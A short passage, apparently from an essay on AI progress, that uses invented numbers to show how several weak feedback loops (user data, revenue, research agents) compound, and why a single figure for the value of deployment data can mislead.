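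Several weak loops can also add up to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 1% improvement brings a further 0.2% through user data, 0.2% through revenue and 0.3% through agents' research. The combined g is 0.7, so an outside gain of 10% ends as 33%. Without the user data, g is 0.5 and the gain ends as 20%. The user data therefore add 13 points here, but they would add only 2.5 if they were the only loop. A single percentage for the contribution of deployment data can mislead, because the same sessions could be worth far more to a company with plenty of chips and capable research agents than to one that has only the sessions.
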